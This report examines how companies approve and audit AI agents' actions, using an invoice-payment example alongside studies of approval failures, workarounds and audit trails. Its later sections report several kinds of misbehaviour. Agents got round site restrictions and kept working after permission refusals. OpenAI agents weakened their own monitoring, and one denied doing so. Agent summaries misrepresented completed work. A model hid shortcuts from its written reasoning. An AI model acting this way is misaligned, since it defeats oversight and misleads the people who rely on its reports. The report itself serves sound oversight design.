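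For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
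| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

With the new display, participants made two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display made people faster and more confident, but they let through just as many errors. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

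Misplaced confidence matters because a manager who feels sure about an invoice won't call the warehouse to check it. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers to flag the approvals that need a second look.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's completed run into a diagram that users could click through. Twenty people judged whether the agent had completed its tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

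The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. In one task, the instructions had mixed up two groups of news articles, so the agent sent each group to the wrong place. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent treated a fictional location on a CV as a real place in Europe. The diagram looked normal and helped only slightly; three of six people noticed the error with it, compared with two of six without it. Every run in the study contained an error, so a display that only made people more suspicious would also have scored well.

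How people used the information mattered too. Those who looked only at the agent's output were right in one of ten sessions, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the instructions, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, and the more careful ones may have done better with any method. Still, comparing sources can reveal an error like the missing chairs, because neither the bill for 100 nor the count of 90 looks odd alone. The manager's screen should show the two figures side by side, and the harness should take both from the company's records.

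The agent's summary is a poor substitute for those records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final summaries with their logs in thousands of real coding sessions and found that, on average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. That figure overstates the problem, because readers don't need to know about every file an agent opened and the study matched each statement to at most one action. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A manager who had approved the plan could read such a summary and wrongly conclude that the agent had followed it.

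### Stopping rejected work and finishing approved work

Even if the manager's screen is excellent and she makes the right decision, the software must still carry it out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* that rejected work must stop and approved work must finish. They call the first requirement *refusal safety* and the second *bounded authorization completeness*, where "bounded" means within a set number of steps. The second requirement covers only actions that are still possible, that the person still authorises and whose conditions still hold.

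Testing one duty alone can be misleading. An agent that never does anything will pass every test of whether it respects rejections, and an agent that does everything will finish all approved work. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each case from the same starting point with both answers, and checked the resulting records instead of the agent's account of what it had done. At any moment, the work the agent still owes is:

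**pending actions = actions approved in the latest decision − actions already completed**

The manager's latest decision replaces her earlier one. If she approves payments to two suppliers and then withdraws one of them, only one payment is still pending.

A decision can fail to take effect at three points. The model may request the wrong tool call, the harness may mishandle the call when it resumes after a pause, or the workflow may route the decision to the wrong branch.

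| Where the decision can get lost | What Deng and colleagues tested | Rejected actions carried out | Approved actions left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Three models on 100 customer-service cases each | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| Harness | CrewAI, a framework for building agents | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| Workflow | Public workflows for n8n, a tool that links applications | 4 of 59 | None, because the comparison required approval to work |

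The models completed nearly all the approved actions, leaving seven unfinished. In one of those cases, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about cancelling another, though the customer had already approved it. In another, it found that an exchange would change the price and asked for confirmation, as a careful employee might. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, a similar share, about 2%, were unfinished.

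The CrewAI failures came from the software around the model. After a pause in a process with parallel or branching steps, CrewAI kept the approval and all the business data but sometimes didn't put the approved step back in its schedule, so the approved action didn't run. When Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through. They found a similar fault in Google's Agent Development Kit. If a person approved two cancellations and the software returned both approvals in one reply, only one cancellation happened, but both happened when the approvals were returned in separate replies.

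A lost approval can cause harm when the approved action was meant to prevent it. If the manager approves a request to cancel a duplicate payment and the cancellation doesn't go through, the company pays twice.

In the four n8n workflows, the action went ahead even if a person clicked "reject". Three of them sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a social media post without checking which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. An auditor who checked only whether an approval step existed would have passed all four.

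Deng and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary companies. They selected cases to expose problems, and the CrewAI runs repeat 42 source tasks under different conditions. If a scheduling fault appears only after certain kinds of pause, its measured rate depends heavily on how many such pauses the test includes. The n8n workflows were public templates with approval steps that the researchers could interpret, and a company might well fix a template before using it.

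A company should test whether its own approval buttons work. It can run the same invoice twice in a copy of its system, approve it once and reject it once, then check the ledger and the list of outgoing payments. The test should include a pause and at least two simultaneous requests, since a simple approval may work while a combined one fails. The software's handling of approvals doesn't decline over the day as a reviewer's attention does, but the company should repeat the test whenever the software changes.

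### When an approval goes stale

An approval can become *stale*, meaning it was right when the manager gave it but is wrong by the time the agent uses it because something changed in between.

Deng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank with Agno, another framework for building agents. A person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment left the account, so the transfer would now break the condition. The transfer went ahead in all four approved cases, and the result was the same with each of the three models.

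For example, suppose the account holds $50,000 and must keep at least $30,000. A transfer of $15,000 would leave $35,000, so the manager approves it. A separate payment of $10,000 then goes out. If the agent still makes the transfer, only $25,000 remains. Both approvals were sensible, and the manager may never have seen the two payments together. Someone in treasury releasing the transfer by hand might have checked the balance first, but a harness makes only the checks built into it.

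Withdrawing an approval can fail in a similar way. In another test, someone sent the agent a new message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving a different one. In all four cases where the person had originally approved the first transfer, the harness carried it out before the agent processed the message. The approved tool call was already waiting in the harness, and the message did not cancel it. A manager who withdraws approval by message therefore needs software that cancels the pending payment.

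In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prevent stale approvals. They point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. In their design, her approval is a record tied to the exact document, the evidence she saw, the version of the policy in force and the steps the process required. The record identifies the document by its *hash*, a short code that is calculated from the document's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

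Just before the agent's action takes effect, a separate program compares the record with what is about to happen. If the document, policy or path doesn't match, the program blocks the action and the case goes back for validation or a new review. Bindschaedler and colleagues also let a company reuse an old decision, but only when the new case matches the old one under strict rules and the system writes a new record for it.

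Their evidence is limited. They showed that a checker rejected artificial plans with missing or misplaced approval steps, and they rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance. They didn't compare their design with a working approval system, so it is unclear how many bad actions the design would prevent.

### What an invoice approval should specify

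Banks face a version of this problem with human customers, since a criminal may try to change a payment after the customer approves it. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the EU's technical rules for payment companies, requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the recipient. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes.

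OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, written for banks and software developers, calls the underlying principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It recommends a final check when the payment executes, a time limit and a new authorisation for each operation. It also recommends that the bank's server, not the customer's device, generate the details the customer sees. For an invoice agent, the harness should therefore fill in the manager's screen from the same data it will send to the bank, rather than let the agent describe the payment in its own words.

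Suppose the manager decides to pay for the 90 chairs that arrived, at $150 each. Because "Invoice approved" could also cover a payment for all 100, her approval should specify the following.

| Term | In the chair example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | One payment against this invoice | A second payment, or a change to the supplier's details |
| Amount | $13,500 | Payment of the original $15,000 |
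| Recipient | The supplier's bank account number | A payment diverted to a new account under the same name |
| Conditions | The receipt still shows 90 accepted chairs, and the budget still covers them | A payment based on facts that have changed |
| Expiry | Friday at 5 p.m. | Use of a forgotten approval months later |

The harness should check all of these just before it sends the payment. If the warehouse rejects five more chairs on Thursday, the request should go back to the manager with the new count. If nothing relevant has changed, she doesn't need to see it again.

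The expiry date is useful even when the software rechecks the conditions, because the conditions cover only the changes that someone thought to list. They might not cover the supplier going bankrupt, or the manager learning that the chairs are unsafe. The expiry date limits how long the approval stays valid after an event like these. When the date passes, the request should return to the manager's queue, because if it just disappears, the supplier goes unpaid while everyone believes the payment is on its way.

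Tighter terms also create more work for the manager. If correcting a typo in the description of the chairs cancelled the approval, she would get many more requests, and approval fatigue would set in sooner. The company should tie the approval to facts that could change her decision, such as the amount and the bank account, and let the agent fix the typo without a new approval.

For frequent small purchases, a manager might prefer to set limits in advance instead of approving each one. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, supports both approaches. A "closed" authorisation covers a specific amount for a finalised purchase, and AP2 uses a hash to tie it to that purchase. An "open" authorisation sets constraints, such as a budget and the permitted payment methods, before the details are settled. An open authorisation to spend up to $20,000 on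 furniture this month would save the manager several prompts, but she would be approving a budget rather than any particular payment. The company would need a separate check to compare the bill for 100 chairs with the count of 90.

For a batch of payments, the EU rules tie the authorisation code to the total amount and the list of recipients. Read literally, the rules would let someone swap the amounts due to two suppliers without invalidating the code, because the total and the names would stay the same. When a manager approves 40 invoices together, the approval should tie each amount to its supplier.

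Exact terms can help even when the reviewers are wrong. In Citibank's Revlon error, all three approvers made the same mistake, but a final check of the amount would have stopped the payment.

The final check works only if every payment has to pass through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that only the program making the check has the login for the external action. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own login, so an agent could bypass the check. If the invoice agent can also log in to the bank's website, it could pay the supplier $15,000 there even though the manager approved only $13,500.

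## Workarounds by staff and by agents

An agent that pays through the bank's website because the approved route is blocked is doing what office staff have long done when the prescribed way to finish a job is slow or closed. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), which draws on more than 300 articles about the practice, defines a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working, made to get past a perceived obstacle to that goal. A workaround requires an established process, a goal, an obstacle, and someone able to think of another way and carry it out.

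Suppose the chairs have arrived, but the warehouse's scanner is broken and nobody has recorded a goods receipt. The three-way match fails, and the supplier is asking for payment.

| What happens next | What it is |
|---|---|
| The clerk misreads the delivery note and enters the wrong quantity | A mistake, because she isn't trying to get past anything |
| She phones the warehouse, hears that the chairs are there and types in the receipt herself | A workaround |
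| She types in a receipt for chairs that never came and shares the money with the supplier | Fraud |
| The manager releases the payment under a written rule for urgent cases and records the reason | A permitted exception |

The honest receipt and the fraudulent one look the same in the system. Alter allows that a workaround may be entirely ethical, questionable or fraudulent. The definition excludes mistakes and crimes by outsiders, but not dishonesty by staff. One of Alter's examples is a field technician who records their own error as "customer error". The clerk's purpose matters a great deal when the company decides how to treat her, but it matters less for the control, because if she can enter a receipt to help a supplier, she can also enter one to rob the company.

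Whether a deviation is a workaround or a permitted exception depends on how managers respond to it. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a study of two organisations, examines cases in which managers could either tolerate a deviation or forbid it. Often they do neither openly. Alter cites a hotel chain that limited its staff's email attachments to a few megabytes. One marketing manager personally paid for a private network connection at home, with the tacit support of two superiors. The work got done, but the policy did not change, so the marketing manager would have had little protection if something had gone wrong.

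### Why people work around controls

Staff often work around controls that delay them. Some insurance call centres require staff to fill in a customer's details before the system will quote a price. Callers want the price first, so staff enter dummy data to reach the next screen. The rule was meant to make customer records complete, but the records end up containing invented details.

Sometimes the software doesn't fit the work. Alter describes a purchasing system that could not issue an order for zero dollars. When a supplier offered something free, staff entered a price of five dollars.

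Targets can also conflict. The hotel chain wanted its sales managers to keep in touch with customers and to use very little bandwidth. They could not easily do both, and saving bandwidth was not their job. Alter expects fewer inappropriate workarounds where rewards align employees' interests with the organisation's.

The five-dollar orders suggest a faulty process, which can be fixed by letting the system accept a zero. But a workaround doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. In five nursing homes, the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication, which were exactly the orders that someone needed to question. Staff entered several smaller doses that added up to the full amount instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or doctor.

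Alter suggests that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people devising them don't know why the rule exists. Some engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as cold. By contrast, a new clerk who splits a large order in two to avoid procurement review may not know why the review exists.

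Research on business process management treats workarounds partly as information. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes how, under suitable governance, a deviation that colleagues see or hear about can lead an organisation to redesign a process or adopt the deviation as official practice. However, staff who expect a reprimand will probably keep their workarounds to themselves.

### Bar-code checks on hospital medicines

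Hospitals offer unusually good evidence because researchers have measured what bar-code scanning of medicines prevents and catalogued how staff get round it. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the bar codes on the package and the patient's wristband. Software compares both with the patient's medication record and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match. The nurse can then correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason. Scanning is a preventive control, but like the warnings shown to the trader at Citigroup, it lets the user proceed anyway.

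*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared units in an academic medical centre before and after it introduced bar codes together with an electronic medication record. The researchers observed 14,041 administrations of medicine and reviewed 3,082 transcriptions of doctors' orders.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
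| Errors in giving medicine, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Errors of this kind that could have harmed the patient | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in transcribing orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors in giving medicine fell by about 41%, and those that could have caused harm fell by about half. Timing errors fell by 27%, but the potential harm from them did not change significantly.

This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other changes during those months may have contributed to the fall in errors. The bar codes also came as part of a package, and transcription errors presumably ended because of the electronic record rather than the scanning. But the observers watched nurses doing real work, so the measured fall in errors already includes the effect of any shortcuts the nurses were taking.

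*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines those shortcuts at five hospitals, studied between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed how the process could fail. They also reviewed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

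Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs, supply cupboards and carts, or wore them on belt rings, so they could scan a code without going to the patient's bed. Others scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in the dose. Some switched off the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. Computer carts sometimes didn't fit through the door of the patient's room, so the nurse scanned the patient while the warning appeared on a screen in the corridor. A second nurse often had to confirm high-risk medicines, and sometimes did so without looking at them.

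Most of the causes were mundane, such as dead batteries, lost wireless connections, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, and packages with no bar code. Some labels reminding staff to scan the bar code covered it. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds. Some workarounds seem quite defensible, such as not waking a sleeping patient to scan a wristband.

In the month of records, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. For about 77% of the medicine overrides, they cited a scanning failure without saying what had failed, and for another 16% they cited a missing or unreadable bar code. These figures don't count workarounds directly. A nurse who overrides the check honestly records that she couldn't scan, but one who scans a copy of the patient's bar code on the doorjamb leaves a record that looks perfect. If a hospital makes overrides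 difficult, its override figures may therefore improve while its patients become less safe.

The same hospitals also got a clear benefit from the system. Over a later year, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which the nurse apparently switched to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding the warning. That is nearly four per 1,000 checks, compared with roughly 84 overrides per 1,000 in the earlier month. The system was still stopping about 65 apparent mismatches a day, which override counts alone would not show.

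Workarounds can be much more common than those overrides. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found workarounds in 66% of administrations, and errors tended to occur alongside them. Difficult conditions, such as a hectic ward, may produce both and so explain part of that link. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which covers 272 nurses, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning.

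*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a study plan that summarises four systematic reviews, reports that barcode checks on medication may reduce errors such as the wrong dose or the wrong patient, but have little effect on timing. Results vary considerably between studies, which suggests that they depend heavily on how a hospital introduces and uses the system. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, reports that the extra steps slow nurses down, although some studies found that the system saved time compared with paper records.

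### What a control can achieve when people often bypass it

A control doesn't need perfect obedience to be worth having. Its value depends on which cases people bypass. If a check catches a share *d* of the errors it sees, and a share *s* of all errors falls in the cases that bypass it, the share of errors it stops is:

**d × (1 − s)**

The important quantity is the share of *errors* that bypass the check, which may differ a lot from the share of cases that do. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices, 20 of them wrong, and a check that catches 80% of the wrong invoices that go through it. Staff bypass the check for 300 invoices.

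| Which 300 invoices bypass the check | Wrong ones among them | Wrong invoices stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine bills from long-standing suppliers | 2 | 14.4 |
| A random selection | 6 | 11.2 |
| Urgent or unusual bills | 15 | 4 |

The bypass rate is 30% in every row, but the control is more than three times as useful in the first row as in the last. Delay and poor fit tend to move a company towards the last row, because they lead people to bypass the control in urgent and unusual cases. The company can find out which row it is in by checking a sample of the invoices that bypassed the control.

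The arithmetic covers only honest errors. A thief who knows about the bypass will use it every time, so the control may not stop any deliberate fraud. This is another reason the clerk's well-meant receipt deserves attention, even if the chairs were in the warehouse.

### Standing permissions for agents

People who supervise agents work around approval prompts too. In its August 2026 article on making auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one standing permission, a rule that lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

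Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% cover a programming language such as Python. Allowing every Python command is almost the same as having no check, because a Python program can read, change or delete files. If both figures are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands.

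Claude Code offers all of these as settings, so for Anthropic they are permitted exceptions. For an employer whose policy requires a person to approve every change, they are workarounds, and the required approvals may have stopped months ago. It is unclear from the figures how many of these users had set up a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the agent can do little harm and switching off the prompts may be sensible.

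*Let the Agent Do It?* helps explain why people grant these permissions. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The reasons resemble those in hospitals and offices. One practitioner complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another had three hours to deliver some work and wasn't going to read anything. A third had worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

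In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people were describing their own diligence.

But the practitioners didn't treat all requests alike. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If people behave as they describe, they bypass the check mainly for harmless requests, as in the first row of the invoice table, and lose little by doing so.

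A blanket rule for Python removes that advantage because it applies equally to commands that read and commands that delete. The user may have written it while thinking of the 50 harmless commands that had just interrupted her, but it also covers the next command, harmful or not. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of the agent's excesses than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model.

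Companies can respond the way they should to the five-dollar orders, by asking what made the control so hard to work with. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends the broadest standing permissions, so the commands they covered go through the classifier. Those permissions apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

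### When the agent finds another way

In 2014, Alter listed as an open question whether software might one day devise and carry out workarounds by itself. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described something very similar. The practitioner refused several permission requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and seemed to have "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

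The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent had broken any rule. Developers design agents to look for another approach after a refusal, which is often what the user wants. An agent that can't open a confidential file may be able to finish the job without it. But clicking "deny" doesn't show whether the user means "don't do it this way" or "don't do it at all".

Suppose the manager rejects a $15,000 payment for chairs because ten of them are missing. An agent that thinks the rejection applies only to that request might submit two requests for $7,500 each. The rejection would prevent this if it applied to the invoice and stayed in force until the warehouse's count changed.

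AI companies have since reported cases from their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In two of the four kinds of action, Claude got round a restriction, such as a fee for access to data. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

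Later that month OpenAI disclosed two cases that concern oversight more directly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and one later denied it. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't count the incidents among its most severe.

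Both companies' reports show that agents sometimes get past a restriction without any attacker or dishonest employee directing them to. Neither report gives a rate. Both describe selected cases, and agents complete a vast number of tasks without getting past a restriction.

### Does the agent know that it is breaking a rule?

A nurse who scans a bar code on a doorjamb knows she is supposed to scan the patient, so she can weigh that rule against the patient's sleep, save the shortcut for a night when the scanner is broken, and explain herself if somebody asks. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) is about the tension nurses feel when they use workarounds to be a "good nurse". Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed workarounds.

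An agent's position may be different, because the harness returns a refusal as text, much like a message that a file is missing or a website is down. A capable agent should try something else when a website is down, but to stop at a refusal, it has to recognise that the message expresses somebody's decision rather than a fault. If it doesn't, it will treat the rule as an obstacle to the task, without the hesitation a nurse might feel.

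The OpenAI cases have other possible explanations. The agents may have misread their instructions and concluded that they had permission, which would be a mistake in Alter's terms, not a workaround. They may have understood that the monitoring should stay on but weakened it because it interfered with the task. Or they may have wanted to avoid being watched, which would be far more worrying. The false denial fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it, since agents also give wrong accounts of their work when they have nothing to hide.

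Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the cause is still unknown, so each of these explanations remains possible.

A company can narrow down why an agent disabled monitoring by repeating the task in a test system and changing one thing at a time. If the agent leaves monitoring on when the instructions explicitly require it, a misreading of the original instructions becomes a more likely explanation. If the agent disables monitoring only when it slows the work, that suggests the agent was working around an obstacle. If the agent disables monitoring even when it doesn't slow the work and the instructions forbid disabling it, a much more serious investigation is needed. These tests can still mislead, because an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

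The remedies also differ. Clearer wording can correct a misreading, but it may do little about an agent that puts the task first. Whatever the cause, an agent that lacks the access rights to change its own monitoring can't do so by following an ordinary instruction too eagerly.

Koppel and colleagues recommend that, with rare exceptions, following a safety policy should be easier than working around it. An invoice agent should therefore have an approved way to leave a task unfinished. When the warehouse has recorded no receipt, the agent should be able to put the invoice in a queue, state what is missing and move on to the next invoice, without the company counting this as a failure. Someone at the company then needs to read the queue and get recurring problems fixed, such as a broken scanner that holds up 40 invoices a month.

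## Audit trails and review after the fact

Whoever reads that queue, or investigates a payment that went wrong, has to rely largely on what the system recorded at the time. An investigator can ask a clerk what she was thinking when she made a payment. An investigator can question an agent too, but the model will write a new answer from whatever text the harness gives it. That answer may be false, as when an OpenAI agent denied having weakened the company's monitoring.

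### What the trail has to hold

An AI agent's audit trail should first identify the agent that acted and the versions of its model and written instructions, since a change to either can change what the agent does. It should also record who set the agent to work and the exact wording of that person's instruction. For each tool call, an investigator needs the call itself, the data the agent read or changed, the result, and the exact terms of any human approval.

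An audit trail should take the result of a call from the system that carried it out, because an agent's own report is unreliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Here is a log for the chairs, with the manager paying only for the 90 that arrived.

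| Time | Who acted | For whom | Instruction, tool call or approval | Data read or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Clerk | Herself | "Check invoice 5518 and request what we owe" | None | Agent 2 starts work, using version 14 of the procedure |
| 9:03 | Agent 2 | Clerk | Read the order and the goods receipt | Order for 100 chairs at $150; receipt for 90 | Database returns both records |
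| 9:04 | Agent 2 | Clerk | Request a payment of $13,500 | Invoice 5518; supplier's account ending 2207 | Harness holds the request |
| 11:40 | Manager | Herself | Approve $13,500 to the account ending 2207, until Friday at 5 p.m. | Order, receipt and invoice, all on her screen | Harness releases the request |
| 11:41 | Harness | Manager | Recheck the receipt and send the payment | Receipt still shows 90 chairs | Bank confirms $13,500 |

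If the company had let the agent log in as the clerk instead of giving it its own account, the same morning would look like this:

| Time | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:03 | Clerk | Opened the order and the goods receipt |
| 9:04 | Clerk | Requested a payment of $13,500 |
| 11:40 | Manager | Approved the request |

The logins are accurate, but anyone reading this log will conclude that the clerk looked at the receipt. If the agent then misreads receipts on 40 invoices, the company will probably retrain the clerk and leave the agent's procedure unchanged. A dishonest clerk can also blame the agent for a payment she made herself. The company can't cut off the agent's access without locking the clerk out. Letting the agent use the manager's account would be even worse, because the log could then show an approval that no person gave.

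Giving the agent a separate account solves most of this, provided the log also records whom the agent was working for. If one agent hands part of the job to another, the log should record each handover so that reviewers can trace the work back to the person who started it.

A log this full copies sensitive material, such as suppliers' bank details and whatever else was in their emails, so the company has to restrict who can read it. It can also leave out what an investigator won't need. For example, the last four digits of an account number are usually enough to tell that one account was swapped for another.

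### Protecting the log from changes

An audit trail is of little use if the person or agent it describes can edit it. The harness should therefore write the log, and neither the agent nor the people who write its instructions should have access rights to change or delete entries.

Companies can also make changes detectable by chaining the entries. Each new entry includes a hash, or short code, calculated from the one before it. If somebody later changes $13,500 to $15,000 in the 9:04 entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the 11:40 entry. Someone with full control of the log could hide this by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone who can't change the log, such as an external auditor.

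The hash chain can show that nobody has altered an entry since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the log includes every action. If the agent pays the supplier through the bank's website, the harness may have no entry for that payment, though an accountant who compares the books with the bank statement would still find it.

### Comparing the log with the prescribed process

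Software can read a log much faster than an auditor can. In *conformance checking*, a program compares the steps a system recorded with the steps the process prescribes. For each event, the log must record which case it belongs to, what happened and when.

Suppose the process for an invoice is enter, match, approve, pay, but the log for one invoice shows enter, match, pay, approve. The program looks for the best way to line up the two sequences. Approval is missing from its place after the match, and there is an approval at the end that the process doesn't allow there, so it counts two mismatches. A common score, called *fitness*, is:

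**fitness = 1 − (mismatches found ÷ most mismatches possible)**

If nothing lined up, all four recorded steps and all four prescribed steps would count as mismatches, for a total of eight. The fitness of this invoice is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

An invoice that someone matched before entering would also score 0.75. That is probably harmless, but paying before approval defeats the purpose of the approval. A company that investigates its lowest scores first could therefore spend its time on the wrong invoices. It also has to prescribe the right process. At the paint company in *BPI Challenge 2019*, a program that expected the same match on every order would flag many correct ones.

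When an agent chooses its own steps, checking for compliance with rules makes more sense than checking for a fixed order. For example, a rule might require every payment to follow an approval for the same amount and account. The program can test this on every payment, whatever steps the agent took, and an auditor can start with the payments that fail.

A case can also pass every such test and still be wrong. For example, nurses scanned bar codes from a doorjamb, and the agent in *TRACE* approved an invoice under an outdated procedure.

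### The $81 trillion credit

A much larger error at Citigroup would probably have passed a conformance check too, because one person had entered the transaction and another had checked it, as the process required. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, the error was missed by a payments employee and by a second official whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day.

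A third employee noticed a problem with Citigroup's account balances ninety minutes after the credit posted. The bank reversed the entry several hours later. It did not confirm the amount, but said that its "detective controls promptly identified the inputting error".

The first two employees checked a transaction, while the third looked at its effect on the balances. The checker found the mistake in the Revlon case in much the same way.

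It also mattered that someone was reading the balances that morning and took the odd figure seriously. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports that Citigroup had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes a payment for the wrong amount but recovers the money. So later checks were catching very large errors fairly often. Nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed, although at that size there are probably few.

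The two Citigroup cases differ most clearly in where the money was when somebody noticed the error. In 2020 Revlon's lenders already had it, and getting it back took a two-year legal battle. In 2024 the error involved only two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, so the bank could reverse it without asking anyone else. Citigroup also said that a payment of that size could not have gone through, and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. The employee who spotted the error in the balances therefore had time to act.

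The case is less encouraging about ordinary errors. As Lake points out, $81 trillion was more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500, so it was bound to distort the balances, whereas an extra $1,500 for ten missing chairs would not.

Citigroup said the episode underscored its efforts to replace manual processes and automate its controls. Automation would presumably reduce typing errors, but an invoice agent can also enter a wrong amount, so the bank would still want somebody to check the balances.

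### When the reasons are missing

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did but may not show why, so companies can also save the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. In the chair example, the reasoning might show that the agent requested $15,000 because it mistook the order for the receipt.

Saved reasoning is useful, but an investigator can't assume it is complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,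 while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

To see how this would affect an investigation, suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grows in line with those signs.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking more shortcuts than before and hiding four times as many, so someone who searched only its reasoning would find fewer and might conclude that it had improved.

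This was a small training run that did not feed into any model Google released, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents companies buy. But Google has some evidence that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model failed to mention about one in nine of its shortcuts.

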